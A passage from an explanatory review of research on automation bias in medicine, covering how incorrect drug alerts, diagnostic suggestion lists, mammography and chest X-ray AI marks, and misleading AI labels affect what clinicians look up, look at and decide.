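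Every student worked through three patients without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with incorrect ones. A correct alert appeared when the student entered the unsafe drug. When the alerts were incorrect, the software didn't warn about the unsafe drug and wrongly warned about a safe one. Students could look up any drug in the *Australian Medicines Handbook*, and each alert gave direct access to the page on its drug. The researchers had told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check and believe the handbook if it disagreed with an alert.

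Students missed the unsafe drug in 49% of cases without alerts and in 8% with correct alerts. With incorrect alerts, they made omission errors in 78% of cases by missing the unsafe drug, and commission errors in 64% by leaving out a safe drug that the software had wrongly flagged. Without alerts, they left out a comparable safe drug in 7% of cases.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera then analysed the log of which handbook pages the students had opened and for how long (*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, 2019). They left out the three patients for whom the experimenters had interrupted students' reading, so the error rates differ slightly from those in the 2017 paper.

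One measure was the share of the time spent on a patient that the student had a handbook page open. It averaged 34% without alerts, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with incorrect ones. Students who missed the unsafe drug had a page open for less of the time than those who caught it (24.7% against 28.4%). With incorrect alerts, students who followed the false alarm had a page open for 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.7% for those who resisted it.

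These averages cover only cases in which the student opened at least one page. That happened in 466 of 720 cases, and missing data and outliers removed another 100. The averages therefore leave out the most extreme form of reduced search, cases in which the student looked up nothing. Alerts also take time to read and answer, so the share would fall somewhat even if students read the handbook for just as long.

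The record of which pages students opened is more informative:

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the page on the unsafe drug | 47% | 44% | 15% |
| Missed the drug after opening its page | 35% | 8% | 46% |
| Missed the drug without opening its page | 57% | 9% | 83% |
| Missed the drug overall | 47% | 8% | 77% |

When the alerts were correct, students who skipped the drug's page did about as well as those who read it. When the software failed to warn about an unsafe drug, students opened the drug's page about a third as often as when they worked without alerts, even though they needed it just as much.

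Every student worked under all three conditions in random order, so this is good evidence that the software changed what they looked up. The evidence that looking up less caused the errors is weaker, because students chose whether to open a page, and those who did may have been more careful in other ways. Lyell and colleagues call a causal link "very likely", which is reasonable because the page contained the information needed to spot the problem.

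But fewer look-ups can explain only part of the increase in missed drugs. If opening the page had helped exactly as much as it did without alerts, the fall in look-ups from 47% to 15% would have raised the share of missed drugs from 47% to 54%, but it rose to 77%. The students who stopped looking may have been the ones who most needed the page, but even if all of them had missed the drug, the share would have reached only about 68%. Most of the remaining increase probably came from students who wouldn't have opened the page even without alerts. Without alerts, some of them spotted the problem from their own knowledge, a kind of checking that a log of opened pages doesn't record. Fewer did so with misleading software. In a separate analysis, Lyell and colleagues found that students who missed the unsafe drug had a lower mental load than those who caught it, which also suggests that they had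 thought less about the case.

Some students opened the right page and still made the wrong decision. Of those who read the page on the safe drug that the software had flagged, 46% left the drug out anyway. Lyell and colleagues compare this to the spacecraft students who looked at information without taking it in. However, computer advice can't be the whole cause, because even without alerts, students missed the unsafe drug 35% of the time after opening its page. With incorrect alerts the rate was 46%, but that figure is based on only 37 cases, and the difference could be due to chance.

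### Reduced search or selective search?

Students mainly checked the drug the software had wrongly flagged. They opened the page on that drug in 49% of cases, about three times as often as the page on the drug that was really unsafe. A general drop in looking things up would not explain this difference, because students would then have neglected the flagged drug too.

The page on the flagged drug was the best place to find out that the alert was wrong, so reading it was not a search for support. Students who read it were much less likely to follow the false alarm (46% did, against 83% of those who hadn't read it). Their behaviour resembles the positive testing that Klayman and Ha described, which here could expose the software's false alarms but not the dangers it had missed.

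The design of the experiment may have exaggerated this pattern. The alert gave direct access to the page on the flagged drug, while students had to open the other pages themselves. Each patient also had exactly one unsafe drug, so a student who had noticed this and believed the false alarm would have had no reason to look further. Because the false alarm and the missing alert always occurred together, the experiment can't show whether students stopped looking mainly because they took the lack of a warning as a sign of safety or because they thought they had already found the problem. Lyell and colleagues also don't report how often students opened the pages on ordinary safe drugs, which would show how much students looked up when nothing drew their attention.

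The results are therefore best described as an uneven reduction in search, with the alerts determining which checks the students still made. They don't establish selective search, because the drugs on a list, unlike pneumonia and a clot, are not rival explanations. Finding one drug unsafe doesn't make the next one safer. If a doctor responds to "pneumonia" as these students responded to an alert, she will check carefully for pneumonia and may never look for a clot. To an observer, that would look just like selective search, even if she had been willing to find the software wrong.

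### GPs who saw a list of diagnoses first

Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, tested whether computer suggestions could broaden doctors' thinking. They recruited 297 British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors), who each diagnosed nine simulated patients online. One patient had chest pain from a pulmonary embolism that a doctor could easily mistake for a chest infection. The GPs read a short note with the patient's age, history and reason for the visit, then asked whatever questions they liked. A researcher on the phone selected the patient's replies, and the system recorded every question and its timing.

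One group of GPs saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The list had 17 entries on average, in random order, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. A second group asked their questions and gave a diagnosis, then saw a list of the illnesses that their questions had not ruled out. They could then ask more questions or change their diagnosis. A third group had no list.

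GPs who saw the list first were right in 69% of cases, compared with 63% for GPs who saw no list. That is about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients, with a plausible range of one in 9 to one in 146. GPs who saw the list late were right in 65% of cases, which was not reliably better than having no list. Kostopoulou et al. repeated the trial in Greece, where early suggestions also improved accuracy (*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*).

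Kostopoulou and colleagues detected no difference between the British groups in the number of questions the GPs asked or the time they took. This counts against a large reduction in search, but provides little evidence about selective search. A GP who dropped two questions about chest infection and added two about clots would have changed the balance of her search without changing the total. The researchers had data on the order of the questions but analysed only their number and the time taken.

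Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) tested a later version of the idea in a setting closer to an ordinary consultation. In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, 34 GPs saw actors playing patients in a mock consulting room. Each GP saw six patients with the usual record system and, on another day, six more with a tool that displayed a list of diagnoses as soon as the GP entered the reason for the visit. Accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3% with the tool. The GPs also ordered slightly more tests (2.8 per patient against 2.5) and took slightly longer (14.4 minutes against 13.7), but both differences could be due to chance. The true effect on tests could plausibly be anywhere from half a test fewer to 1.2 more. The GPs were also a little more certain of their diagnoses with the tool, so the list doesn't seem to have improved accuracy by leaving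 them in more doubt at the end.

### What the GPs wrote down

*Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* (Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney, 2021) is the only analysis of these consultations that covers the balance of the information as well as the amount. The researchers studied the 34 GPs' notes. Five other GPs judged which findings a doctor might reasonably ask about for each diagnosis. The researchers then calculated what share of the findings in each set of notes related to the GP's final diagnosis.

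That share fell from 71% without the tool to 63% with it. The average number of recorded findings related to the GP's own diagnosis rose from 8.4 to 9.6, while the number of other findings rose from about 3.8 to 6.1. If the notes faithfully recorded the questions, this would be good evidence that the list widened the GPs' search.

However, without the tool, nearly three-quarters of the GPs wrote their notes only at the end of the consultation. By then they had made their diagnosis and might have left out findings that no longer seemed to matter. With the tool, they entered findings as they went along, because the order of the diagnoses changed in response. They may have asked the same questions in both sessions but written down more of the answers with the tool. Kostopoulou and colleagues interpret the result mainly as evidence of bias in medical records, and it supports that conclusion better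 than any conclusion about how GPs search for evidence.

A finding could also be related to the diagnosis without supporting it, just as a patient can answer no to a "confirming" question, so the 71% may include findings that went against the diagnosis.

### Why a list may work differently from a single answer

A doctor who sees a list of possible diagnoses can search well without trying to prove herself wrong. If the list includes both pneumonia and a clot, and she asks about the usual signs of each, she will ask about the patient's calf and recent operation. If the screen showed only pneumonia, she would ask only about fever and phlegm. The 2017 tool made it easier to check for the signs of each diagnosis, because GPs could click on a diagnosis to see its symptoms and signs.

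A list in random order also gives her less reason to stop searching. In the invented example of the breathless patient, a scan cut the doctor's error rate from 20% to 6% after the software gave the single answer "pneumonia". If the software had listed both illnesses, they would have remained equally likely, and the same scan would have cut her error rate from 50% to 7.5%. So if clinicians search less after a single answer, part of that drop may be a sensible response to information that the list doesn't contain.

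Timing probably matters too. GPs who had already given a diagnosis gained little from the late list, although they could reopen the case. They may have been reluctant to abandon an answer they had just given. But the late list also differed in content because the researchers had tailored it to each GP's questions, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

The British trial also tested its software under more favorable conditions than Lyell's experiment did, because the GPs' lists always included the correct diagnosis. If a list omitted the clot, a doctor might check every entry, feel that she had been thorough, and never think of the clot.

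A list of suggested diagnoses can also reassure a doctor who has already made up her mind. In the online experiments in which the surest doctors asked for the least information, the researchers also varied whether the list included the most likely diagnosis. Doctors who had already thought of that diagnosis tended to ask for less information when they saw it there, and to read new, ambiguous findings as more favourable to it. Most of the differences in those experiments were small enough to be due to chance, and the suggestions had no clear and consistent effect overall. Still, none of the other studies comes as close to showing that a computer's agreement can narrow a doctor's search. The result suggests that a doctor who sees her own diagnosis on a list of 17 may notice only that one and treat the list as a single answer.

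None of these trials compared a list with a single answer in similar groups of doctors, and all used much simpler software than current AI. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have logged which records clinicians opened, what they asked the patient or which tests they ordered after an AI system suggested a diagnosis. Researchers have since recorded what clinicians type into chatbots and where they look on a screen, but a doctor can question a chatbot at length without asking the patient anything. The 2014 trial logged all the GPs' questions in order. Sorting those questions by the diagnosis they relate to would show whether the early list changed how much the GPs asked about each diagnosis, as well as their final answer.

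## Eye-tracking studies of where clinicians look when AI advises them

Lyell's log recorded which handbook pages the students opened, but not what they read on them. An eye tracker gives better evidence of what someone reads. Typically, a device in front of the screen shines infrared light at a person's eyes and films the reflections. A computer then uses the reflections to work out where on the screen the person is looking. Some researchers use camera glasses instead, so that people can walk around.

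When people look at a page or a scan, their eyes jump from spot to spot and rest briefly on each one. Researchers call each rest a fixation. They outline regions of interest, such as a monitor, a chart or the tumour on a scan, so they can report how soon a person looked at a region, how many fixations fell inside it and how long those fixations lasted.

### What gaze can and cannot show

An eye tracker records where a doctor looks and for how long, but not what she is thinking. If the doctor treating the breathless patient looks at the words "swollen calf" for three seconds, she may be starting to worry about a clot, or she may be deciding that the swelling comes from an old football injury.

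A missing fixation is better evidence, because a clinician can't have weighed a line of the notes that her eyes never reached. This is less certain with a picture, because people also see the area around the point they are looking at, though less sharply.

Radiology researchers use gaze to sort missed abnormalities into three kinds of error. In a search error, the radiologist never looked at the abnormality. In a recognition error, she looked too briefly to take it in, and in a decision error, she looked for longer but still judged it harmless. A radiologist who makes a decision error may have discounted what she saw, but she may also have honestly misread a faint shadow.

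Eye tracking also covers only the evidence already in view, so it can't show which questions a doctor didn't ask or which scans she didn't order.

### Intensive-care doctors and dangerous doses

Researchers at Imperial College London built a mock intensive-care room with a mannequin as the patient, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a large screen for the AI's advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part. Nagendran and colleagues analyse the eye movements of the 19 whose gaze the equipment could track reliably.

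Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor examined the mannequin, read the chart and chose hourly doses of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. The AI's recommended doses appeared only after this, along with four explanations, and the doctor could then change the prescription.

The researchers had made up all six recommendations. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a large increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose heart valves were leaking. The first recommendation was always safe, to build some trust. The researchers told the doctors that the AI had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet evaluated it on new patients.

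The doctors also said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its doses automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Festor and colleagues also report a figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations, which includes cases in which the doctor only asked for a senior opinion. The doctors did neither for about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

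After the advice appeared, the doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. This counts against the idea that they accepted the advice without checking it, since they would then have had no reason to look longer at unsafe doses. Nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation. The doctors made 94 fixations on the explanations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but with 19 doctors this difference could be due to chance. The researchers also used the same explanations for a patient whether the dose was safe or not, so it is hard to say what the doctors would have learned by reading them more closely.

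The doctors looked at the chart and the monitor no more after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues conclude that the doctors made no visible effort to find out why the advice might be wrong. That may be true, but the doctors had just examined the patient and chosen their own dose, so they didn't need to reread the chart to see that an extreme dose was wrong. An error closer to normal practice would have been a better test of whether doctors recheck the chart and monitor.

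Unsafe recommendations influenced doctors' prescriptions even when the doctors spotted the danger. The weight of advice did not clearly differ between safe and unsafe recommendations, and the same weight means a bigger change when the advice is extreme. Noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The doctors who moved furthest towards an unsafe dose tended to ask for senior help, which might have corrected the prescription in a real hospital.

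Nagendran and colleagues found no strong link between the number of times a doctor's gaze fixated and how far that doctor moved towards the AI's advice. The doctors also did not look more at the explanations they later rated as more useful. A doctor who looks at a recommendation for a long time may go on to follow it or reject it.

The experiment can't show how advice shapes a doctor's first search, because the doctors finished that search before the advice appeared. If the AI's doses had been on the screen when they walked in, they might have read the chart with those doses in mind. Choosing a dose before seeing the advice may also have protected them, since it gave them something to compare the advice with. The doctors were under no time pressure, and only six of the 19 with usable gaze data were senior.

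### Radiologists reading mammograms with AI

In breast screening, radiologists can see the AI's advice while still searching the image, so studies there come closer to recording the first search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2025) reports a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. They read them with and without commercial software that placed each examination in a risk category. They could also switch on marks showing suspicious regions, each with a score from 1 to 100.

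| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |
| Share of breast area covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Time before first looking at the lesion | 3.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| Cancers detected | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 89.0% | 91.1% |

Of these differences, only the smaller area and the longer look at the lesion are too large to put down to chance. But a combined measure of accuracy also clearly improved. Given one woman with cancer and one without, the radiologists would have rated the one with cancer as more suspicious 93% of the time without AI and 97% with it.

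Gommers and colleagues counted a part of the breast as covered if it lay within 2.5 degrees of a fixation, which is about 2.5 centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. Even without AI, the radiologists covered only 11.1% of the breast but still detected four out of five cancers, so they must have decided where to look partly by using their less sharp vision around each fixation. The fall in coverage to 9.5% with AI therefore doesn't mean they left more of the breast unseen.

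The researchers found no clear change in the rates of search, recognition or decision errors. Search errors should have become more common if the narrower gaze had made radiologists overlook cancers. The radiologists also covered more of the breast before switching on the marks than afterwards, so some of the narrowing came from checking marked regions after a wider look.

The radiologists spent less time on examinations that the software rated low-risk and more on those it rated medium to high. In *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from RSNA, which publishes *Radiology*, Gommers suggests that a low score probably reassured them. Spending less time is sensible when the low score is right, but a wrong one gives the radiologist a reason to hurry through the examination of a woman who has cancer. An average over 75 cancers can't show how often that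 happens or how much harm it does, because good software would mark most of them.

### Cancers the software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 examinations without AI, then read them again six weeks later with marks from a commercial system. The researchers deliberately included examinations that the system got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something suspicious in 14 of the 20 healthy women.

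For the 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from ten cancers detected to five or six. But for the 14 healthy women with false marks, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, or from three women to five or six.

The changes in gaze were small by comparison. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a typical reading took 25 seconds when the software showed no marks, so the difference is less than one fixation per examination. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as attributing the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses", but such a small difference seems unlikely to explain why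 readers missed almost half the cancers they had found before. The fixation rate also doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancer. They may have skipped it, or looked at it and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

Readers also looked more briefly when the software marked a healthy breast, with fixations averaging 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Taib and colleagues call this a "quicker, more superficial review". Less looking accompanied worse decisions about the cancers but better decisions about the healthy women, so gaze alone is a poor measure of how well someone has examined an image.

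The software's scores may explain both results. It marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100, so many marks must have carried low scores. AuntMinnie describes one healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10. Without AI, six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it, but with AI only two did. A score of 35 may well reassure a reader who is worried about a shadow, even though the researchers counted the mark as a false alarm. When the software missed a cancer, the absence of any mark would be even more reassuring. If so, readers became less suspicious wherever the software gave a low score or no mark, which helped the healthy women and harmed the women with cancer.

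The results may have a more ordinary explanation, because everyone read without AI first. If the readers had for any reason become more reluctant to call women back by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women, as they did. Taib and colleagues report that gaze changed only when the software was wrong, which is some evidence against such a general shift. But only six healthy women had correctly unmarked mammograms, so a small change in how readers looked at those would have been hard to detect. The readers' detection rate on the 26 cancers that the software marked correctly is a stronger test, because general reluctance should have lowered it too.

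Sánchez treats the study as a signal that needs confirming, which seems right. The readers knew mammography well but had little experience with AI, and they used only one company's product. They also could not have known that the software would be wrong in nearly half the examinations, so it was not foolish to trust it as they would have in a clinic.

### Chest X-rays, where gaze widened

AI marks can widen a clinician's search instead of narrowing it. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) showed three radiologists 180 chest X-rays, with and without boxes around possible lumps in the lungs. Where a box correctly marked a lump, the radiologists reached it 1.3 seconds sooner but took 4.9 seconds longer over the whole image. Their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers'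 attention* (2015) describes a study of bowel scans in which older computer-aided detection software also drew readers to growths sooner but lengthened the reading.

The researchers had told the chest X-ray radiologists that the boxes had a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, so the radiologists knew to expect errors and had a good reason to keep looking. They always read the X-rays with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. If they read faster the second time because they were more familiar with the task, the boxes would seem to have slowed them down and widened their gaze more than they really did.

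Matsumoto and colleagues compared gaze only on X-rays with correct boxes, but they also report each radiologist's accuracy when the software was wrong. Twelve X-rays showed a lump that the software had not boxed. One radiologist judged eight of these correctly without AI and only two with it, while the other two radiologists did slightly better with AI. The one who did worse was also the fastest reader and covered the least of the lungs on the correctly marked X-rays. This result comes from one person and twelve images, but that radiologist's gaze had also widened with the boxes when they were correct, so a wider search on those images does not show that a radiologist will be accurate when the software misses a lump.

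### Is narrower gaze bias or good use of advice?

In the mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, the radiologists' narrower gaze looks like good use of the AI's advice. With the AI, they were more accurate and took about as long, and the researchers detected no increase in search errors. A radiologist with a reliable hint about where to look should spend more time there than on the rest of the breast.

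The narrowing doesn't fit the definition of selective search either, because a close look at a marked region can show that it is harmless as easily as confirm a cancer. But as with the drug alerts in Lyell's experiment, clinicians can't find what the software missed by checking what it flagged.

The software's marks can therefore harm patients whose disease it misses, and whether that harm outweighs the benefit depends on how many such patients there are. Suppose that marks raise radiologists' detection of marked cancers by 8 percentage points, an invented figure, and lower their detection of cancers the software misses by 32 points, as in the study by Taib and colleagues. If the software misses one cancer in ten, overall detection rises by 4 points, a gain of 7.2 from the marked cancers minus a loss of 3.2 from the missed ones. If it misses one in five, the gain and the loss cancel out.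 The software missed 35% of the cancers in Taib and colleagues' test set, and at that rate overall detection would fall by 6 points.

Screening programmes use software that should miss far fewer cancers than that, and a large Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews found no rise in cancers appearing between screening rounds when radiologists used AI. On that evidence, a radiologist is right to let good software guide where she looks. She will still be more likely to overlook some of the cancers it misses, and she can't tell from the screen which mammograms those are.

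## Experiments in which visible evidence contradicts the AI

Researchers can also show clinicians evidence that contradicts the AI's advice and see whether they follow the advice anyway. This requires no eye tracker or log of what clinicians look up, so it is practical with hundreds of participants. However, the researchers see only the decision, not how the clinician reached it.

### Sixty patients with a meaningless label

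Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two online experiments in which physicians could learn from their own patients that an AI was wrong. The physicians imagined treating a rare, invented disease called Lyndsay syndrome with a drug still under development. An AI had classified each patient as highly sensitive or less sensitive to the drug. The researchers told the physicians nothing more about the AI, not even whether anyone had validated it.

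Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, in random order, half with each label. The screen showed only the patient's disease and label. The physician decided whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. After the last patient, the physician rated how effective the drug had been for each type of patient, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

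Patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered if they got the drug and 20% if they didn't. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug. Vinas and colleagues define effectiveness as the difference between the two recovery rates, so the correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

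| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: average rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: average rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians, who had more than ten years' experience on average, treated "highly sensitive" patients far more often and rated the drug about 20 points more effective for them. In the first experiment, this kept some imaginary patients from recovering. Giving the drug to all 60 would have cured about 42, but at the rates in the table, about 34 would have recovered. Most of the other eight had the "less sensitive" label.

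### Choosing whom to treat

The physicians' treatment choices also affected what they could learn. In the first experiment, a physician who treated patients at the average rates would have seen about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients recover, and 48% of the "less sensitive" ones. The label would have seemed correct, but only because the physician had believed it and treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients with a drug that worked equally well for both groups. To test the label, the physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered equally often.

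Vinas and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias may partly explain the result, because people who use a treatment mainly where they expect it to work get a one-sided view of it. This pattern resembles the positive testing that Klayman and Ha described. But the one-sided evidence may have been a side effect of trying to help patients rather than test the label. In the first experiment, leaving a "highly sensitive" patient untreated for comparison would have cut that patient's chance of recovery from 70% to 20%.

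This can't fully explain the second experiment. Because the drug did nothing, about 21 of the 30 patients with each label would have recovered no matter how many of them the physician treated. Anyone who compared the two groups would have seen no difference, yet the physicians' ratings differed by 20 points.

### The causal illusion

Vinas and colleagues describe the belief that the useless drug worked as a causal illusion. People are prone to this mistake when a supposed cause and an outcome are both common, because they often see the two together. At the average treatment rates, a physician in the second experiment would have seen roughly these results:

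| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive", given the drug | 16 | 7 |
| "Highly sensitive", not given the drug | 5 | 2 |
| "Less sensitive", given the drug | 8 | 3 |
| "Less sensitive", not given the drug | 13 | 6 |

The 16 patients in the first row who took the drug and got better are easy to remember. To realise that the drug had not helped them, the physician also had to notice that five of the seven untreated patients got better without it. A physician who gave the drug to every "highly sensitive" patient would have had no untreated patients in that group for comparison.

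The researchers chose a recovery rate of 70% because earlier work had found that the illusion is stronger when recovery is common. The illusion would probably be weaker for a disease that few people survive without treatment.

The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. The physicians may have rated how often treated patients got better and ignored the untreated ones. Some may have thought this was what the question meant. That would explain why their ratings hardly changed when the drug went from effective to useless.

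It wouldn't explain the lower ratings for "less sensitive" patients, who also recovered 70% of the time when treated. The label must have affected those ratings, either directly or by changing how many of these patients the physicians treated. The rating of 51 in the first experiment was almost exactly right. This was probably luck, because the physicians who tested the useless drug gave it nearly the same score.

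Physicians who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients rated the drug as more effective for them (a correlation of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second). Treating more patients may have strengthened the illusion, or physicians who came to believe in the drug may have used it more. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't prove a causal link.

### Was it reasonable to trust the label?

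Vinas and colleagues consider the more charitable explanation that relying on the AI may have been sensible. Most physicians work with classifications and protocols that other people have tested, and have good reason not to overrule them lightly. In this experiment, the participants also faced an unfamiliar disease and had no other medical information.

A rough calculation supports this for the first experiment. Suppose a physician starts out 90% sure that the label is meaningful, and takes it to mean that the drug cures 80% of "highly sensitive" patients and 50% of the others. She treats 27 of the first group and 17 of the second, close to the average numbers, and sees 19 and 12 recover. These results are about nine times as likely if the true rate is 70% in both groups as if her assumption is right, so she should now be only 50% sure that the label is meaningful. She should still expect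 a gap of 15 points between the groups, half the original 30. The gap in the physicians' average ratings was 18.5.

A physician who started out only 50% sure should have ended up expecting a gap of just 3 points. The researchers asked about trust in the AI only after the task, and only in the first experiment, so nobody knows how sure the physicians were at the start. The size of the gap therefore doesn't prove that they ignored the evidence.

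By the end of the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". Those who gave higher ratings were not detectably more influenced by the label in their treatment choices, which is surprising if physicians followed the AI mainly because they trusted it. What people know about the AI may still matter, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that students acquired less of an AI's bias in a related task when they had been warned.

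The ratings of the useless drug are harder to justify. The instructions had described the drug as unproven, and among the "less sensitive" patients a typical physician could compare 11 treated patients with 19 untreated ones. An unbiased physician might have remained unsure, but had little reason to rate the drug at 47. This mistake doesn't depend on AI. In an earlier study by the same researchers, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, lay people made the same two mistakes with labels that the researchers had not attributed to an AI. The physicians' experiments had no group with labels from a human source and no group without labels, so they can't show how much the mention of AI added.

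### Wrong categories for mammograms

Unlike the physicians in those experiments, radiologists reading a mammogram have medical knowledge to draw on and can check an AI's suggestion against the image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast findings that helps determine the next step in a patient's care. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

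| Experience | Number of radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the group sizes and says the most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience. When the AI suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow it than either of the other groups.

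These figures overstate the harm from wrong suggestions because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones, and the radiologists read no images without suggestions. Suppose, for illustration, that inexperienced radiologists would have been right 60% of the time on their own. Wrong suggestions would then have lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points, and right ones would have raised it by 20. The 60-point difference in the table combines the two effects.

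A newer study by Pesapane and colleagues (2026), described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, did include unaided reading. The researchers showed 200 mammograms to six breast radiologists and shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category. When radiologists saw the recommendation before making their own decision, they followed a wrong one in 65 of 180 readings (36%). When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%).

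In those 61 readings, the radiologists had already examined the image without the AI and reached the right answer, so the advice can't have distorted their first search. It may have distorted a second look, or they may simply have accepted the advice. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the 36% includes readings in which the radiologist would have picked the same wrong category without the AI.

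### When all the evidence is in the text

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote the cases, including the imaging findings, and two radiologists checked them. A radiologist is less likely to overlook a finding in a short written report than in an image. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, in one of two versions. The first agreed with the experts, and the second differed from the first by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of a case, chosen at random.

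The ten early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound and in 45.3% when it was misleading. For cancers, their rate fell from 92% to 48%. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about equally well with sound and misleading estimates (90.7% and 89.3%).

The early-stage residents were shown the same findings as the advanced ones, so their errors are unlikely to have come from failing to find the evidence. Many of them probably didn't know enough to judge what they had read. Even when the AI's estimates were sound, they put only 44% of the cancers in the right BI-RADS group. Their median confidence in the AI also fell less when the estimate was misleading, from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale, compared with 5 to 1 among the advanced residents.

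The advanced residents' resilience seems to conflict with the results of Dratsch and colleagues, whose most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. But the residents worked from descriptions in words, so part of the radiologist's job was already done, and an estimate 33 points off is fairly easy to doubt. The comparison also had only ten residents in each group, too few to establish that advanced training protects people in general.

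### The same advice from a machine or a colleague

Clinicians might follow an AI because it is an AI, or because they tend to accept advice from any source that seems competent. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant read eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the suggestions were right and two were wrong. Human experts had written all of them, but the researchers told some participants that they came from an AI called CHEST-AI and others that they came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. They described both sources as performing on par with experts.

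When the advice was wrong, accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower among the radiologists and about 38 points lower among the other physicians. The supposed source made no detectable difference in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they weren't detectably less likely to follow it. Asking clinicians what they think of AI may therefore reveal little about how much they rely on it.

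The difference in accuracy is partly due to the method. The physicians answered by agreeing or disagreeing with the suggested diagnosis, so someone who agreed every time would have scored 100% when the advice was right and 0% when it was wrong. As in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, nobody worked without advice. The wrong diagnoses also came with plausible but false findings, so a physician who accepted those findings was misinformed about the evidence as well as the conclusion.

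Gaube and colleagues' results are weak evidence that some physicians are consistently easier to mislead than others. They call the 28% of radiologists who followed wrong advice both times "susceptible", and the 28% who rejected it both times "critical". If every radiologist had a 50% chance of following wrong advice each time, 25% would fall into each group. The other physicians followed wrong advice about 62% of the time. If they had all been equally likely to follow it, 39% would have done so both times and 14% neither time, close to the actual figures of 42% and 17%.

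### Explanations that revealed the flaw

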